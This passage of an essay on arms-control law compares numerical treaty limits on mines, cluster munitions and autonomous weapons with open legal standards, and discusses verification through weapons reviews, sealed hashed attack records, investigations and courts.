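The protocol also requires anti-personnel mines to give a metal detector at least as strong a signal as 8 grams of iron would. Armies could meet this requirement cheaply by attaching a piece of metal to older mines before laying them, and anyone with a detector can check whether a mine complies.

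States softened these limits. They could postpone compliance for up to nine years, and China, Pakistan and Russia did so. The protocol defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode near a person, so states can dispute whether the definition covers an anti-vehicle mine that a person can also set off. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need to destroy themselves only "to the extent feasible", and in 2006 the CCW's members failed to agree on stricter rules for them.

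The ICRC recounts that an overwhelming majority of states decided that restrictions weren't enough and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Even a mine that no longer works is a problem for the people clearing it, who can't tell it from a live one. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the ban, but the numerical limits still bind them. The 8-gram figure reflects the detectors of the 1990s, and although newer ones can find much less metal, being out of date does the figure little harm.

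The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions. It exempts a weapon only if it contains fewer than ten of them, each weighs more than 4 kg, each is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and each has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. By the end of 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 179 million submunitions.

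The exemption covers two European artillery shells, SMArt 155 and BONUS, because each releases two submunitions that search for a vehicle as they fall. These submunitions are small autonomous weapons. In 2008 the drafters treated a munition's ability to find its own target as a safeguard, since it would explode on a tank instead of lying in a field, but states are now negotiating a new instrument because of that same ability.

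The United States stayed outside the convention and set its own limit. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that from the end of 2018 it would no longer use cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. In 2017 it dropped the deadline because it lacked replacements, and in 2023 it sent Ukraine shells that it said had failure rates of up to 2.35%.

A government can abandon a numerical limit, but when its commitment is precise, others can see that it has changed its position. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the mine ban between December 2025 and February 2026. These governments had to notify the other members, give reasons and wait six months. A government that has promised only "control and human judgement" can loosen its interpretation without telling anyone.

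### The case for open standards

Precise limits can rule out weapons that they should allow. The American CBU-105 bomb carries ten submunitions, which release 40 warheads that search for vehicles and destroy themselves if they find none. It has one submunition too many for the exemption, and its warheads are too light. Its defenders said that less than 1% of the warheads were left unexploded and that the alternative was to drop many ordinary bombs. However, investigators in Yemen found warheads in 2015 that had failed to work as designed, so the drafters had some reason to be cautious.

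Courts can also convict people under open standards. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. One incident was the shelling of a football match. The judges accepted that many soldiers were there, but held, without relying on a formula, that an attack on a crowd of about 200 people, including numerous children, would clearly be excessive.

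The same tribunal had more trouble with artillery in Croatian towns. In the case against the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, the trial judges treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of an unlawful attack. In 2012 the appeals judges found that the trial judges had not justified this figure, and acquitted Gotovina by three votes to two. The court had needed a number to judge a technical weapon but chose one only after the event, which supports Kaplow's point about doing this work in advance.

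Armies also turn proportionality into numbers for their own use. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the Secretary of Defense's approval for air strikes expected to kill 30 or more civilians. The figure determined who had to decide, not whether a strike was lawful. Rules for autonomous weapons could do the same, for example by requiring a general's signature for any search over inhabited land that lasts more than an hour. Such a threshold does less damage if it is slightly wrong, because it doesn't forbid the attack.

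A treaty could therefore keep the open-ended duties and add numerical minimums. Staying within a time limit would not excuse a commander who expected excessive harm, just as a driver at the speed limit must still brake for a child. Officers might treat meeting the minimums as permission to attack, and only training and prosecutions can do much to prevent that.

### Who could discover a breach

A precise rule constrains an army only if somebody can find out that the army broke it.

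| Check | Breach it could reveal | Who would learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | A design that the army can't use lawfully | The state's own defence ministry |
| Inspection and intelligence | Large-scale testing or deployment of banned weapons | Other governments and a treaty body |
| Sealed records | An attack without a human command, or outside its limits | A treaty body, months later |
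| Incident investigation | A strike on the wrong object or in the wrong place | Victims, other states and often the public |
| Criminal trial | A violation that somebody committed knowingly | A court and the public |
| Claim against a state | Unlawful harm, even if no individual is guilty | The injured state and a court |

Legal review is the earliest check and can stop a weapon before it hurts anyone. More than 170 states belong to Additional Protocol I, which requires these reviews, but published counts have put the number of states known to conduct them regularly at around 20 or fewer. Others may conduct them without announcing it, since they don't have to publish the results. The United States isn't a party to the protocol but has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s.

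Reviewers ask whether a weapon is lawful in its normal or expected use, so they won't catch an army that later sends a weapon approved for the open sea over a city. The ICRC says a state must review a weapon again if changes to its software affect how it selects or attacks targets. That is a heavy burden on states whose drones are updated every few weeks. The ICRC thinks rigorous reviews should already produce many of the limits it recommends, but acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law requires. Two honest reviewers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same munition. A numerical limit would make this less likely.

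### What inspectors can't see

Inspectors can count missiles, but a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may be physically identical. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) explains that a ban on all armed uncrewed aircraft would be easy to check, because bomb bays and mountings under the wings are visible. But about 40 countries own such aircraft and won't give them up. If only autonomous attack is illegal, the difference between a legal aircraft and an illegal one lies in the software. Armed forces would be unlikely to let foreign inspectors read it, and even if they did, technicians could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

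Large programmes are harder to hide. Gubrud and Altmann argue that militarily powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing in autonomous operation. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they expect routine inspections and national intelligence to reveal any activity large enough to threaten another state's security. That may be true of big swarms, but it is less plausible for a small module that steers a cheap drone, because a firm can test it in a field.

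Some bans have worked without any checks on compliance. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays can't detect. But few armies saw much advantage in those weapons. Autonomous weapons react faster than people and keep working when their communications are jammed, so a government that suspects its enemy of cheating has a strong reason to cheat too.

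### Sealed records

Because nobody can verify the software in advance, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking afterwards whether a person ordered each attack. Their method has four steps:

1. During an attack, the army records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander.
2. A computer calculates a hash from the record, a short code that changes if anyone later alters even one bit. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
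3. A "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores the code with the time. A second box on the weapon stores the same code and the time of firing.
4. A treaty organisation collects the codes. If it later doubts an attack, it asks for the record, calculates the hash again and compares the two.

Altmann suggests delaying disclosure by months, probably not much longer than a year, so that the army can keep its secrets until they no longer matter. Altmann would choose which attacks to check at random or when something looks suspicious. One warning sign would be a swarm that splits into more groups than an army could have operators for.

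Random checks can be efficient. If 100 of 10,000 attacks were made without a human command, examining 300 records chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This assumes that the army registered every weapon. An unregistered drone leaves no code to compare, although its wreckage would itself be evidence.

A matching hash proves that nobody changed the record later, but an army could still have staged the video. Gubrud and Altmann also concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Even a proven command doesn't show that the officer used judgement, since an officer who approves everything leaves a flawless record. But the video would show what the officer saw and for how long, which investigators usually don't know. If a milk tanker was plainly visible and the officer approved the strike in two seconds, investigators could learn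 a lot from the record about the quality of control.

The method doesn't yet suit many of the weapons now in use. Most attack drones destroy themselves on impact, and Altmann says rules for such weapons still need to be worked out. One option is to send the drone's information to the control station just before the attack, but jamming may prevent that. Altmann also lists cheating as a problem for further study.

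Gubrud and Altmann designed the method to prove direct control, but it could also support limits that people set before launch. An army would seal the mission file, containing the target profile, area, time limit and expected harm to civilians, so that nobody could rewrite it after a bad strike. If the file set a limit of one hour from 14:00 and the munition hit something at 15:40, investigators could prove a breach without recovering data from the munition. The time of the strike would not prove a breach if the file specified only a "suitable" duration.

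### Investigations and courts

After a strike, investigators can often establish what exploded, where and roughly when. Fragments may show which model of weapon was used, but not whether it was in autonomous mode. Limits on place and target are therefore easier to enforce than limits on human involvement. Private groups can do some of this checking. Gubrud and Altmann describe the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, which campaigners run, as the de facto verification mechanism of the mine ban.

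Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker knew that the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive, so a commander who trusted a bad error estimate will usually be acquitted. Proving that a commander knowingly exceeded a one-hour limit would be simpler, but exceeding the limit is a crime only if a law makes it one. Gubrud and Altmann want each member state to impose penalties for breaches, and to make soldiers responsible for refusing to take part in violations and for reporting them.

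Sometimes nobody is guilty because many people each made a small contribution. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) proposes treating responsibility as collective in such cases. That describes a network of designers, planners and operators well. But criminal courts convict individuals, so collective responsibility fits better with claims against states.

Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation for violations. The injured state can bring a claim without identifying a guilty soldier, but it needs a court with jurisdiction, and most states can avoid jurisdiction by withholding consent. It also needs evidence that the other side usually holds.

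The International Court of Justice dealt with missing evidence in its first case. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines. In 1949 the court still held Albania responsible, reasoning that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and that Albania had failed to warn the ships. Because Albania had exclusive control of its territory, the court let Britain rely more freely on inference. A treaty on autonomous weapons could build on this principle by requiring a state that fails to produce a record matching its sealed code to prove that its forces stayed within the limits.
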